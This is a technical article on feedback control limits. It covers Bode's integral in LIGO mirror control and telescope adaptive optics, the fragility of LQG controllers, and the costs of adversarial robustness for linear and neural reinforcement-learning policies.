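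Buchli and colleagues cite Bode's integral as a reason for this design. They did not expect their policies, although nonlinear, to suppress control noise at every frequency. They chose to suppress it in the band where gravitational-wave signals matter and left the control signal as free as possible elsewhere, where noise could increase.

They trained the policy in a linear simulation fitted to measurements of the real mirrors. Each episode simulated 1,024 seconds. Between episodes, the program varied the frequency of the unstable mode by up to 20% and the strength of the noise by up to a factor of five. The network reads the last second of measurements and issues 256 commands a second. Its output passes through a function that levels off, which keeps the commands within a fixed limit.

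On 5 December 2024, the policy controlled the loop alone for more than ten minutes. Control noise between 10 and 30 Hz fell by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of the band. This met the design goal of a tenth of the unavoidable quantum noise from the light. An earlier policy had run for a total of well over an hour in April and August.

### What the policy gave up

In the paper's supplement, Buchli and colleagues describe the policy as having similar control authority to the linear controller below 3 Hz, but its overall pitch error was almost three times as large.

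| Test | Controller | Pitch error (nanoradians) | Control signal, 10–30 Hz (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Linear | 28 | 0.68 |
| August 2024 | Neural policy | 84 | 0.16 |
| December 2024 | Linear | 28 | 0.79 |
| December 2024 | Neural policy | 83 | 0.025 |

(All figures are root mean squares. The angles use the paper's estimate of 2.5 nanoradians per count.)

LIGO could tolerate weaker rejection of ground motion because pitch error only has to stay within 250 nanoradians. The requirement is no stricter because other parts of the alignment system already let the laser spot wander by about a millimetre, so holding this angle more tightly would gain little. The linear controller was rejecting far more ground motion than it had to, and the policy traded the excess for lower noise in the band that matters, as a designer guided by Bode's integral would.

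The August and December policies had nearly the same pitch error, but the December policy put one-sixth as much noise into the band. The plant was the same, so most of the August policy's remaining noise was a training artifact. Between the two policies, the team changed the pitch-error filter and the network architecture, and doubled the length of the history that the network reads.

Although the policy reduced noise, its output above about 5 Hz varied more in strength from moment to moment than the linear controller's did. The resulting bursts are weak, but Buchli and colleagues warn that they could complicate searches for gravitational waves if the detector becomes more sensitive.

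In a smaller test on a prototype interferometer at Caltech, the improvement similarly depended on what the reward covered. The reward scored low-frequency errors as mirror angles, and the policy reduced all of them. When the team expressed the same errors as sensor readings, some had not improved.

### Did the network beat linear control?

The old LIGO controller was tuned by hand, so beating it does not show that a network can beat linear control in general. For a fairer comparison, Buchli and colleagues used convex optimisation to compute a series of linear controllers, each with the best combination of pitch error and control noise that their constraints allowed. In simulation, these performed similarly to the neural policies. The December policy did somewhat better than the linear controllers that used the same length of history.

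This lead does not mean that the network passed a fundamental limit. The simulated plant was linear with Gaussian noise, and both performance measures were root mean squares. If such a plant is known exactly and nothing restricts the controller's memory, the LQG controller, which is linear, minimises any weighted sum of the two mean squares, so no neural network can do better. The optimised linear controllers fell short of LQG performance because they could use only 256 past readings and had to satisfy a robustness condition that was stricter than necessary. Buchli and colleagues note that these controllers may not be the best possible.

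Training varied the unstable mode and the noise level, so the network could learn to infer the current conditions from recent measurements and adjust its behaviour. This could give it an advantage over a fixed linear controller, which has to use one compromise for all conditions. The published comparison does not separate this possible advantage from the effect of the extra restrictions on the linear controllers.

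The team judged the optimised linear controllers unfit for the real observatory, despite their good predicted performance. The controllers were unstable on their own, so their output would grow without limit if something interrupted the loop. Their unstable poles also add to the amplification that Bode's integral requires. They also reacted violently to disturbances. In one simulated test, a short burst near the frequency of the unstable mode caused a very large response in an optimised linear controller and a mild one in the neural policy. Buchli and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit built into the network's output.

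As with the stick, the nonlinear policy's clearest advantage was in its response to large disturbances, which Bode's integral does not cover. But the policy had no mathematical guarantee of robustness. Before each deployment, the team relied on simulations with altered plants, stronger noise, sudden bursts and added delays.

### Telescopes that correct for the air

Adaptive optics is a good place to look for the waterbed effect because the plant is simple. Turbulent air distorts the starlight entering a telescope. A sensor measures the remaining distortion hundreds or thousands of times a second, and a deformable mirror changes shape to cancel it. The mirror roughly follows the controller's commands, apart from a delay of two or three frames. The plant has no unstable poles, so for a stable linear controller, ln|S| averages to zero over frequency. Correia (2018), in *Advanced control laws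 for the new generation of AO systems*, states Bode's integral in this form and calls the resulting amplification a "rebound".

Most telescopes use an integrator, which at each frame adds a fixed fraction of the measured error to the mirror's correction. This is the rule from the water tank, with a longer delay. An LQG controller instead uses a model of the turbulence to predict the distortion at the moment the correction will take effect. In Correia's example, a tenfold drop in frequency improves the integrator's rejection tenfold and the LQG controller's a hundredfold. Bode's integral applies to both controllers, so the LQG controller's better rejection at low frequencies must be offset by worse rejection at other frequencies. The expected disturbance and noise determine which frequencies those are.

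Landman, Haffert and colleagues (2020), in *Self-optimizing adaptive optics control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network to do the same job without giving it a model. At each frame the network receives the latest error and its own previous command, and it carries a memory from one frame to the next. In a simulation at 1,000 frames a second with a three-frame delay, it corrected the overall tilt of the incoming light. The disturbance had a spectrum like that of real turbulence, strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones.

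Because of the delay in the loop, the integrator with the best fixed gain amplified disturbances around 70 Hz, which produced a bump in the spectrum of the remaining error. With this simulation's delay, the loop would oscillate on its own at 100 Hz if the integrator's gain reached about 0.62, and smaller gains still leave it prone to overshoot at somewhat lower frequencies. The neural controller rejected low-frequency disturbances better than the integrator and had no such bump. Its overall error was about 25% lower in both the simulation and a laboratory test.

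The neural controller improved rejection with no bump, but it was still subject to the waterbed effect. *Self-optimizing adaptive optics control with Reinforcement Learning for high-contrast imaging* (Landman, Haffert and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same work, reports that the controller added power at high frequencies and identifies this as the waterbed effect. The network avoided overshoot by taking account of commands it had already sent but whose results it had not yet seen. It then amplified frequencies where the turbulence is weak. In the simulated spectrum, the disturbance has about 70 times less power at 350 Hz than at 70 Hz, so the same amplification does far less harm at 350 Hz.

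The network improved most on the integrator when correcting vibrations. When the disturbance consisted of three steady vibrations in each direction, the network's error was about 6 times smaller than the integrator's in simulation and 2.2 times smaller in the laboratory. In one direction, the vibrations were at 13, 37 and 91 Hz. The integrator reduced the first, left the second unchanged and amplified the third, while the network almost completely removed all three.

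Bode's integral allows this because a narrow band contributes little to the integral. If a controller reduces vibrations a hundredfold over a band 1 Hz wide, out of the 500 Hz available at 1,000 frames a second, it can balance the integral by amplifying disturbances at all other frequencies by less than 1%. Linear controllers can do this too. The planet-imaging instruments SPHERE and GPI already use LQG control, a linear method, to remove vibrations.

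In another laboratory test, the frequency of the vibration changed at random between episodes. The trained network reduced the vibration at every frequency in the range, from 0 to 1.8 Hz, without any change to its weights, whereas an integrator with a fixed gain amplified it from 1.25 Hz upwards. A nonlinear controller may have an advantage here because it can identify which frequency is present and concentrate on that one, while a fixed linear controller has to divide its rejection among all the frequencies at which the vibration might occur. A steady vibration is also completely predictable once its frequency, amplitude and phase are known, so the information-theoretic limits leave plenty of room for improvement.

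### A test on real stars

Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues (2026), in *On-sky demonstration of reinforcement learning for adaptive optics control*, tested a learned controller called PO4AO on a 1.52 m telescope at the Observatoire de Haute-Provence in France, where real air and a real telescope produce messier disturbances than a laboratory vibration. PO4AO trains two networks while it runs. One predicts the next measurement from recent measurements and commands. The other is the policy, which is trained on those predictions. The system updated the policy about every two seconds and sent 500 commands a second to a mirror with 241 actuators.

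The table gives the best Strehl ratio each controller achieved over three nights in June and September 2025. The Strehl ratio is the peak brightness of a star's image as a fraction of the peak a perfect telescope would produce.

| Night and star | Integrator | PO4AO |
|---|---|---|
| First night, Vega | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Second night, Vega | 18.2% | 26.5% |
| Second night, HD 177809 | 12.9% | 22.5% |
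| Second night, HR 8004 | 9.9% | 18.9% |
| Third night, Alpha Cassiopeiae | 8.0% | 13.3% |

PO4AO did better than the integrator every time, even though its software added about 0.7 milliseconds of delay and skipped about one frame in twenty. On the first night, a faulty motor shook the telescope. Compared with the integrator, PO4AO cut the resulting vibration by a factor of 4.5 at 80 Hz and 8 at 150 Hz, but it made no difference to another vibration at about 175 Hz.

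The comparison was not quite even on the first two nights, because the integrator used the same gain for all stars, bright or faint, and a different gain could have improved its results. On the third night, Nousiainen and colleagues tuned the gain by hand and ran a faster version of the integrator. PO4AO's images were again clearly sharper, but the sensor data showed a much smaller improvement than the images did, and the team could not explain the discrepancy. They think more nights are needed to confirm this result.

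They also fitted a linear rule to the commands that each controller had sent. As expected, the integrator's new correction for each actuator was −0.7 times that actuator's latest error. PO4AO's rule gave a negative weight to the latest error and a positive weight to the one before, which is equivalent to extrapolating from the error and its most recent change. It also used errors from neighbouring actuators, mostly along one direction, probably that of the wind. The wind carries turbulence across the telescope, so errors upwind of an actuator indicate what will reach it next.

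A good predictive controller should do this, and a linear one can also do it. The test compared PO4AO only with integrators. It is good evidence that learning on the telescope improves on the usual method, but it cannot show whether a nonlinear policy improves on the best linear one.

### Can a network pass Bode's limit?

In *WaveDriver*, Gerard, Geringer-Sameth and colleagues (2026) compare neural controllers with LQG control for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA is developing to look for Earth-like planets. They assume that the telescope's optics must hold the shape of the incoming light steady to 10 picometres (trillionths of a metre) over ten minutes. The segments of its main mirror can probably move no more than 10 times a second, because faster commands would make the telescope's structure vibrate.

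Gerard and colleagues trained networks that read the last 100 measurements and the last 100 commands. They trained some to reproduce the ideal correction, calculated by looking ahead in the recorded disturbance, and others by reinforcement learning. In simulation, the networks only matched the best integrator and an LQG controller, and none of the controllers reached 10 picometres. They suggest looking for cases where linear control cannot meet the requirement without violating Bode's theorem but a nonlinear neural controller might. Their example is a controller whose bandwidth is "at or above the frame rate".

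When disturbances are random and Gaussian and the mirror and sensor respond linearly, LQG control with an accurate model gives the smallest mean-square error any controller can achieve, so a network can match it but not beat it. If the simulated disturbances were Gaussian, as is usual when a program generates them from a spectrum, the theory predicts the tie between the network and LQG control.

If a Gaussian disturbance carries over a fraction ρ from one frame to the next, every controller leaves at least √(1 − ρ²) of it, even with perfect measurements and a delay of only one frame. Gerard and colleagues consider disturbances of 100 picometres, and reducing these to 10 would require a ρ of at least 0.995. A shorter frame raises ρ because the disturbance has less time to change, whereas a larger network has no effect on it.

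A bandwidth above the frame rate has a different problem. At 10 frames a second, with each measurement averaged over the whole frame, a disturbance at 12 Hz can produce exactly the same readings as one at 2 Hz that is a sixth of its size. Any controller, linear or not, sends the same commands in both cases, so those commands cannot be right for both. Even if the disturbance were known to be at 12 Hz, the mirror would stay still for a tenth of a second at a time while the disturbance went through more than a full cycle.

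The suggestion is more plausible for disturbances slower than half the frame rate that have some structure their spectrum doesn't capture. The laboratory test by Landman and colleagues used one such disturbance, a vibration with a changing frequency. The suggestion is also more plausible with a nonlinear sensor, because an LQG controller based on a linear model would get wrong estimates from it. In either case, a network could outperform every fixed linear controller without contradicting Bode's theorem, which applies only to linear loops.

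Gerard and colleagues also seem to overstate Bode's theorem in the other direction. They take it to imply that even the best linear control cannot reduce the error below the noise in the raw measurements. But the theorem restricts S, and sensor noise reaches the output through T, which can be small at all frequencies if the plant is stable. For example, an integrator with a gain of 0.1 and a one-frame delay reduces white sensor noise to 23% of its RMS amplitude. If the disturbance drifts slowly enough, this controller still tracks it, and the total error can be well below the noise in a single measurement.

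Their practical proposal is to add a second deformable mirror that can move much faster than the main mirror's segments, and to use a laser on a separate spacecraft as an artificial star bright enough for short exposures. This does not depend on passing any limit. They calculate that, for one of the disturbances they consider, exposures of 20 milliseconds or less would be enough to reach 10 picometres with only an ordinary integrator.

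## How much ordinary performance does worst-case protection cost in linear control?

Bode's integral limits every linear controller but doesn't determine which one a designer should use. The three gains in the tank example all obey it, yet they differ in how well they handle ordinary inflows and the worst one. Choosing among such controllers involves a separate trade-off between nominal performance and protection against bad disturbances or an inaccurate model. For linear plants, engineers can calculate the size of this trade-off.

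### An optimal controller with almost no margin

LQG design minimises the nominal cost. If the controller can measure every state of the plant exactly, the optimal controller is a set of constant gains. In continuous time, the loop is then guaranteed to stay stable under a phase error of up to 60 degrees, or if the actuator loses up to half its strength. Usually the controller can't measure every state, so LQG adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the states by running a model of the plant and correcting it with each measurement. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

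His proof is a small example:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v,

where w is a random disturbance of intensity σ and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates with the gain g = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as the one in the model. The loop is stable only if all the coefficients of its characteristic polynomial are positive. The last coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)fg, so the loop is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(fg). Since f and g are both at least 4, an actuator 6.25% stronger than expected is always enough to destabilise the loop. When q and σ are both 1,000, 0.09% is enough. The same algebra gives |S| = 1 + fg at zero frequency, so the peak of |S| is at least 17 for every choice of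 q and σ.

A different controller can avoid this result on the same plant. The plant has two unstable poles at 1 per second but no unstable zero and no delay, so the earlier bounds allow a peak close to 1 if the hardware is fast enough. For example, the simple controller u = −(15y + 8ẏ), filtered with a time constant of 0.01 seconds, keeps the loop stable for every m above about 0.26. It has a higher average cost than the LQG controller because it passes on more sensor noise, but it doesn't require knowing the actuator's strength to within a few percent.

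### Reinforcement learning finds the same fragile answer

A learning algorithm that optimises the same cost function should end up near the same controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a version of Doyle's plant sampled every 0.1 seconds, with q = σ = 1,000. Their policy was a linear controller with two memory states and four adjustable parameters. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random initial settings. To save time, they calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so the experiment shows where a well-functioning learner would end up without the effects of noisy data.

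| Controller | Average cost | Actuator strengths that keep the loop stable | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 times nominal | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 times nominal | 0.33° |

The search worked well, bringing the learned policy within about 8% of the optimal cost, but the policy was nearly as fragile as the optimal controller. This fragility came from the training objective, which assumes that the plant in use is exactly the plant in training and so doesn't penalise a policy for relying on that assumption.

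Venkataraman and Seiler removed it by changing the training plant. In each training run, they multiplied the command by 1 + δ, where δ was a random number between −b and b. A policy that works only at the nominal actuator strength then earns a poor average reward. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the margin grew, but performance on the nominal plant got worse.

On this plant, adding more random disturbance during training has the opposite effect and makes the margins smaller. Doyle had already pointed out that engineers often turned up the disturbance in the design model, or reduced the penalty on control effort, believing this made a loop less sensitive. In his example both changes increase fg. A random disturbance does not depend on the command, whereas the effect of an error in actuator strength grows with the command.

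It also matters where the disturbance enters. In Doyle's example, w pushes both states. If the filter is instead designed for a disturbance that enters only through the actuator, raising that disturbance's assumed intensity does restore the margins. For q = 1, the range of tolerable strengths approaches that of the controller that measures both states, which tolerates any strength above 0.47. This method, called loop transfer recovery, grew out of a suggestion at the end of Doyle's paper.

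A second example shows that fragility does not require an unstable plant or a policy able to represent the exact optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler used a simplified model of a flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration at 10 radians per second. The optimal LQG controller has four memory states and tolerates gain changes of only about 0.9%. In 25 training runs without actuator perturbations, policies with three memory states reached LQG costs 4% to 18% above the optimum and tolerated gain changes of 1.3% to 31%. At least one policy therefore had a comfortable margin with a cost at most 18% above the optimum, but nothing in the reward favoured it over the fragile ones.

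### The price in the water tank

The tank, where x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t) and u = −kx, is simple enough to show the whole trade-off. Let the cost be the average of x² + u², and let the inflow d be white noise with variance 1. The nominal cost is then

(1 + k²) / (k(2 − k)).

The worst-case gain counts both the level and the pump command as outputs. For k up to 1, the most damaging inflow is constant, and the worst-case gain is √(1 + k²)/k. For k above 1, the most damaging inflow reverses every minute, and the worst-case gain is √(1 + k²)/(2 − k).

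| Gain k | Nominal cost | Worst-case gain from inflow to level and command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.667 | 2.24 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.90 |
| 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.41 |
| 1.2 | 2.542 | 1.95 |

Only gains between 0.618 and 1 involve a trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance. A designer who starts at 0.5 can improve both by raising the gain, and one who starts at 1.2 can improve both by lowering it. Controllers like these are off the frontier, so a designer can make them more robust without giving up ordinary performance.

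On the frontier, the first reductions in worst-case gain raise the nominal cost only slightly. Moving from 0.618 to 0.758 lowers the worst-case gain by 13% and raises the nominal cost by 3.4%. Moving all the way to 1 lowers the worst-case gain by 26% but raises the nominal cost by 24%. The nominal cost rises slowly at first because it has its minimum at 0.618, where its curve is flat, while the worst-case gain is already falling steadily there.

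Of the frontier gains, 1 is the most robust against the inflow, but not against other disturbances or errors. Its |S| peaks at 2.00, compared with 1.45 for the gain of 0.618, and it tolerates less error in the pump. The loop goes unstable if the pump moves 2/k times as much water as the controller commands, which is 3.2 times for k = 0.618 and twice for k = 1. Raising the gain from the optimum therefore gives more protection against a lasting inflow, while lowering it gives more protection against fast changes in the measured level or a badly calibrated pump. Either change worsens ordinary performance.

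The gains of 0.618 and 1 stay on the frontier even if the controller may have memory, because the first has the lowest possible nominal cost and the second is the unique controller with the lowest possible worst-case gain. The gain of 0.758 does not. Consider

u(t) = −0.618x(t) − 0.111[d(t−1) + 0.4d(t−2) + 0.16d(t−3) + …],

where the controller works out each past inflow from the change in level. This has the same worst-case gain of 1.66 but a nominal cost of 1.656, which removes about 30% of the price of that protection. It saves money by responding more strongly only to inflows that persist.

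Adding memory to the controller would keep lowering its nominal cost slightly, however much memory it already had. Alexandre Megretski proved that when a limit on the worst-case gain is tight enough to matter, the linear controller with the lowest nominal cost cannot be a ratio of polynomials, so no controller with a finite number of memory states can match it exactly. Malik, Kargin and colleagues (2024) describe this result in *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control*. They derived a formula for the optimal controller in a setting where it also has access to the current disturbance, and showed how to approximate it with finite memory. An engineer who compares only simple controllers will therefore overestimate how much nominal performance must be given up for robustness, though in the tank the difference is small.

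### Random noise and an adversary together

The gain of 0.758 comes from a method in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The method adapts adversarial training from machine learning, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors. Here the disturbance is the sum of random noise and a second part chosen by an adversary, who sees the state, the command and the current noise and has a limit on average power. The designer minimises the expected cost under the adversary's most harmful choice. The problem reduces to LQG without the adversary and to H-infinity without the noise.

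To solve it, Lee and colleagues first replace the power limit with a price: the adversary pays γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. For the tank their equations reduce to

P = ½(1 + √(1 + 4γ²/(γ² − 1))), M = Pγ²/(γ² − P), k = M/(1 + M).

When γ is infinite, the adversary does nothing, and k is 0.618. At γ = 2, k is 0.758. As γ falls to √2, k rises to 1, and below √2 no controller can keep the cost finite.

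The gain rises because the adversary's best strategy makes the tank less stable. At γ = 2, the adversary adds 0.78 times what the next level would otherwise have been, pushing the water further in the direction it has already gone. The tank then behaves like an unstable plant that multiplies its level by 1.78 every minute, and a more unstable plant needs a higher gain.

The price of protection is the nominal cost of this controller minus the lowest nominal cost. For a single state it equals

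(k − k*)² · (R + B²P*) · (variance of the state),

where k* is the LQG gain, R is the weight on control effort, B is the strength of the actuator and P* is the value of P when γ is infinite. For large γ, k − k* shrinks in proportion to 1/γ², so the price shrinks as 1/γ⁴. In the tank it is 0.055 at γ = 2, 0.0026 at γ = 4 and 0.00015 at γ = 8.

Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with this 1/γ⁴ rate for plants with any number of states, provided the controller can measure them all. Their upper bound is proportional to 1/ν, where ν measures how well the actuator can push the state in the hardest direction to reach. ν is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, the sum of AᵗBBᵀ(Aᵗ)ᵀ over several time steps, where the matrices A and B describe the plant and its actuator. The lower bound is proportional to η², where η measures how far a disturbance can push the state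 in the easiest direction while the ordinary optimal controller is running. Robustness therefore sacrifices little ordinary performance if the actuator can push the state well in every direction, and sacrifices more if the ordinary controller leaves the state easy to disturb in some direction.

Suppose the pump in the tank example has authority B, meaning that one unit of pump effort changes the level by B units instead of 1. The controller with the lowest worst-case gain still removes the whole excess each minute, but it uses 1/B units of effort per unit of excess.

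| Pump strength B | Lowest nominal cost | Nominal cost with the most protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.207 | 1.25 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1.618 | 2.00 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.562 | 5.00 | 95% |

Halving the pump's strength makes the relative loss of ordinary performance from full protection about four times as large. This loss is a physical limit for the stated cost function and disturbance, though a better pump would reduce it.

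### Poor sensors raise the price too

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), Lee, Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to controllers that must estimate the state from noisy measurements. For the estimation problem alone, observability takes the place of controllability. A state is poorly observable if large changes in it barely affect the measurements. The bounds cover two special cases: an adversary who disturbs the plant but not the sensor, and a plant with one state and one measurement.

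These formulas are better for identifying trends than for estimating the size of the performance loss. For a one-state filter with γ = 4, the lower bound stayed close to the true loss, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. Lee and colleagues have no bound on the loss when estimation and control are combined. Their iterative procedure for computing the controller works well in practice, but they have not proved that it converges.

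Their simulations fill part of this gap. In one, the plant is a position that integrates a velocity, and a number ρ sets how strongly the velocity affects the position in each step. A small ρ makes the position hard to control and the velocity hard to observe. As ρ fell, both costs rose, and the difference between the ordinary and the robust controller grew. It grew most when the controller had to estimate the state as well as control it, because the difficulties of estimation and control compounded.

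They then studied the pole on a cart, using the same masses and length as Xu and colleagues. For the linearised plant, lowering the watched point made the trade-off between nominal and adversarial cost steeper. A low watched point therefore raises the minimum worst-case gain and also increases the nominal cost added by moving from the average-case optimum to a robust controller.

In a final test, Lee and colleagues applied the linear controllers to a simulation of the full nonlinear pole, with a small random force and no adversary. Even in these ordinary conditions, the robust controller had a clearly lower average cost than LQG when the watched point was at 0.95, 0.90 or 0.85 m, and its advantage grew as the point moved down. Its cost was similar to that of an established method that minimises the H2 norm under a limit on the H-infinity norm.

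LQG has the lowest nominal cost only on the plant it was designed for. Here the design model was linearised and crudely converted to 0.04-second steps. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to linearisation. The time steps may also have mattered, because an uncorrected lean grows by 12.9% per step in the design model but by 13.7% over the same interval in the continuous simulation. Whichever error was responsible, a small mismatch was enough to make robustness improve ordinary performance instead of reducing it. A measured loss of ordinary performance is therefore evidence of a real trade-off only if the ordinary controller was tested on the plant it was optimised for.

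### Does accuracy prevent robustness?

Learned controllers often use a neural network to measure positions from camera images. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) argue that such systems face a fundamental trade-off between accuracy in the conditions they were trained for and robustness when conditions change. Their motivating example is a car whose camera network was trained in clear weather and makes larger errors in rain.

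The theorem behind this claim concerns the filter that processes the network's output. The measurement is y = Cx + v, where v has covariance R, and the filter corrects its prediction by a constant gain K times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. Al Makdah and colleagues define accuracy by the mean square error of the estimate and fragility by the rate at which this error rises as R increases. They prove that, among filters whose error stays within a given limit, the lowest achievable fragility strictly decreases as the limit is relaxed. The Kalman filter is at one end of this trade-off curve, with the smallest error and the highest fragility of the filters on it. For a stable plant, the filter at the other end has K = 0 and ignores the camera. Its fragility is zero because measurement noise cannot affect its estimate, just as observation perturbations cannot affect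 a controller that ignores its sensor.

A one-state example shows what the theorem involves. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with w of variance 1, and the sensor noise had variance 1 in training. The mean square error of a filter with gain K is

[(1 − K)² + K²R] / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²].

The error is a straight line in R, and a larger K makes the line steeper.

| Actual noise variance R | Error of the filter tuned for R = 1 (K = 0.60) | Error of a more cautious filter (K = 0.40) | Error of a filter tuned for the actual R |
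|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.41 | 1.39 |

The cautious filter is better only when R exceeds about 1.7. Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a vehicle that tracks a path by camera. The Kalman filter did better when the noise was close to its nominal level, and a robust filter did better when the noise was much higher. In their illustrated example, the actual noise variance was 25 times the nominal one.

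The theorem takes A, C, R and the covariance of w as given, so it would hold even if an infinite dataset had determined them exactly. The paper lists limited data, changes in the weather and tampering among the reasons R might be wrong. According to its abstract, however, increasing the size and variety of the training data improves robustness while limiting accuracy. This doesn't follow for size, because more data from the same conditions brings the estimated R closer to the true one, and a filter with the right R is the most accurate. More variety can limit accuracy, because a single constant gain chosen for both sun and rain has to be a compromise.

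The result's practical importance therefore depends on the noise statistics being wrong and the gain being constant. The last column of the table shows what a filter could achieve if it were given the current noise level. A filter can estimate that level from recent differences between its predictions and its measurements, and adjust its gain to match. The theorem doesn't cover such filters. They would still need time to detect a change, so they would lose some performance when conditions shift suddenly.

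Al Makdah and colleagues also tested six filters on realistic, non-Gaussian camera errors from CARLA, a driving simulator. The most accurate filter in clear weather was again the most sensitive to rain. But here they measured sensitivity as the increase in error divided by the clear-weather error. This measure makes a more accurate filter look more sensitive even if rain adds the same error to every filter, because its increase is divided by a smaller clear-weather error.

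The paper distinguishes its measure from adversarial robustness. The measure describes how the average error changes when the noise changes, whereas an adversary picks the single most harmful perturbation. The result therefore does not by itself show that accurate perception makes a controller easier to attack.

### What more data can buy

Some other guarantees do depend on the amount of training data. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) treat the trained network as a sensor with a bounded error. Near a training example, the error is at most the error at that example plus a constant times the distance from it. They estimate the constant by sampling densely around the training examples. A robust controller then keeps the plant close enough to the states visited in training that the bound remains valid.

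Denser data reduces the largest error the controller must guard against, so both accuracy and robustness can improve. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables but does not depend on the number of pixels in the image. The analysis assumes that a given state always produces the same image, or that any variation has a bounded effect on the network's output. If rain changes the output by more than this bound, adding clear-weather images does not restore the guarantee.

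Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate how much not knowing the noise statistics raises the average cost, compared with an ideal linear controller designed for the true distribution. The designer has a finite number of recorded disturbances and minimises the average cost under the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the recorded one. If ρ is large enough to include the true distribution, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to ρ when ρ is small, and to ρ² when it is larger. More samples allow a smaller ρ, so the extra cost goes to zero as data accumulates.

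Their bound can require an enormous number of samples. The number grows as 1/εᵈ, where ε is the tolerated extra cost and d is the number of random quantities in a whole run. For a plant with one state and one sensor over ten steps, d is 20, and halving ε multiplies the required samples by about a million. The number actually needed is probably much lower. Martin and Belgioioso show that the cost of a linear controller depends on the distribution only through its covariance, and estimating a covariance takes far fewer samples than estimating a whole distribution.

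Their result applies when the recorded disturbances come from the same distribution as the future ones. In the tank, a designer who is unsure of the inflow's variance or pattern can learn both by recording it for longer, and then drop the extra caution. A designer who wants protection against a constant inflow that has never occurred still has to accept the 3.4% or 24% penalty, because recording ordinary inflows doesn't make the worst one less harmful.

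## Are the trade-offs reported for neural policies avoidable?

An engineer can calculate how much ordinary performance the water tank must lose to gain a given amount of protection, but the equivalent limit for a simulated robot with a neural policy is unknown. Experimenters can only train policies, attack them and compare the returns, so an apparent trade-off may arise only because the policies are far from the best achievable combinations of performance and protection.

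Theorists have also disagreed about whether the trade-off is avoidable. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy that does best under attack in every state may not exist, so later methods tried to balance return without an attack against return under attack. In 2024, another group proved that, under a certain assumption, the two do not conflict.

### An adversary between the sensor and the policy

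In the state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary chooses its observation perturbations by a fixed rule ν, which always replaces a given state s with the same false state from the permitted set B(s). For a given policy π, let V(s) be the lowest expected return from state s that any such rule can cause. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

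where π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it sees ŝ, p gives the probabilities of the next state, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to V, so for a small, known system it is easy to measure how robust a given policy is.

Finding the best policy is harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single policy is optimal from every starting state, and it never needs to act at random. With an adversary, neither is guaranteed. Suppose a robot stands at door A or door B, and the adversary can make either look like the other. Turning left earns one point at door A, and turning right earns one point at door B. Let a and b be the probabilities that the robot turns left when it sees A and when it sees B. The adversary shows whichever door is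 worse for the robot, so the expected return under attack is min(a, b) at door A and 1 − max(a, b) at door B.

Always turning left earns 1 at door A and 0 at door B, and always turning right does the reverse. The returns under attack at the two doors never add up to more than 1, so no policy is best at both. Tossing a coin earns ½ at each door, and no deterministic policy earns at least ½ at both. Zhang and colleagues prove both points in general terms with their own counterexample.

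The door example also has an unavoidable trade-off. If each door is equally likely and a is at least b, the average natural return is ½ + (a − b)/2 and the average attacked return is ½ − (a − b)/2, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Training cannot change this, because an adversary who always shows door A leaves the robot with no information about where it is. Memory would help only if the robot could use something it saw earlier to identify the door it was approaching.

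### Two sources of weakness

A policy can fail under attack even if its network has learned perfectly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish this intrinsic weakness from the neural network's errors. They demonstrate it on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where they can compute the optimal policy exactly, without a network. This policy reaches the goal when there is no adversary, but it repeatedly enters a trap when an adversary can make each cell look like one of its neighbours.

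For the same grid, they also computed a policy that uses past observations, and it withstands this adversary. Once the adversary's rule is fixed, the policy has only partial information about the true state, and using earlier observations usually helps in such problems. In their experiments on simulated robots, recurrent networks were also more robust than networks without memory.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the robot trains. If another route has only a slightly lower natural return, a robust policy should take it. If there is no other route, the robot has to accept the risk.

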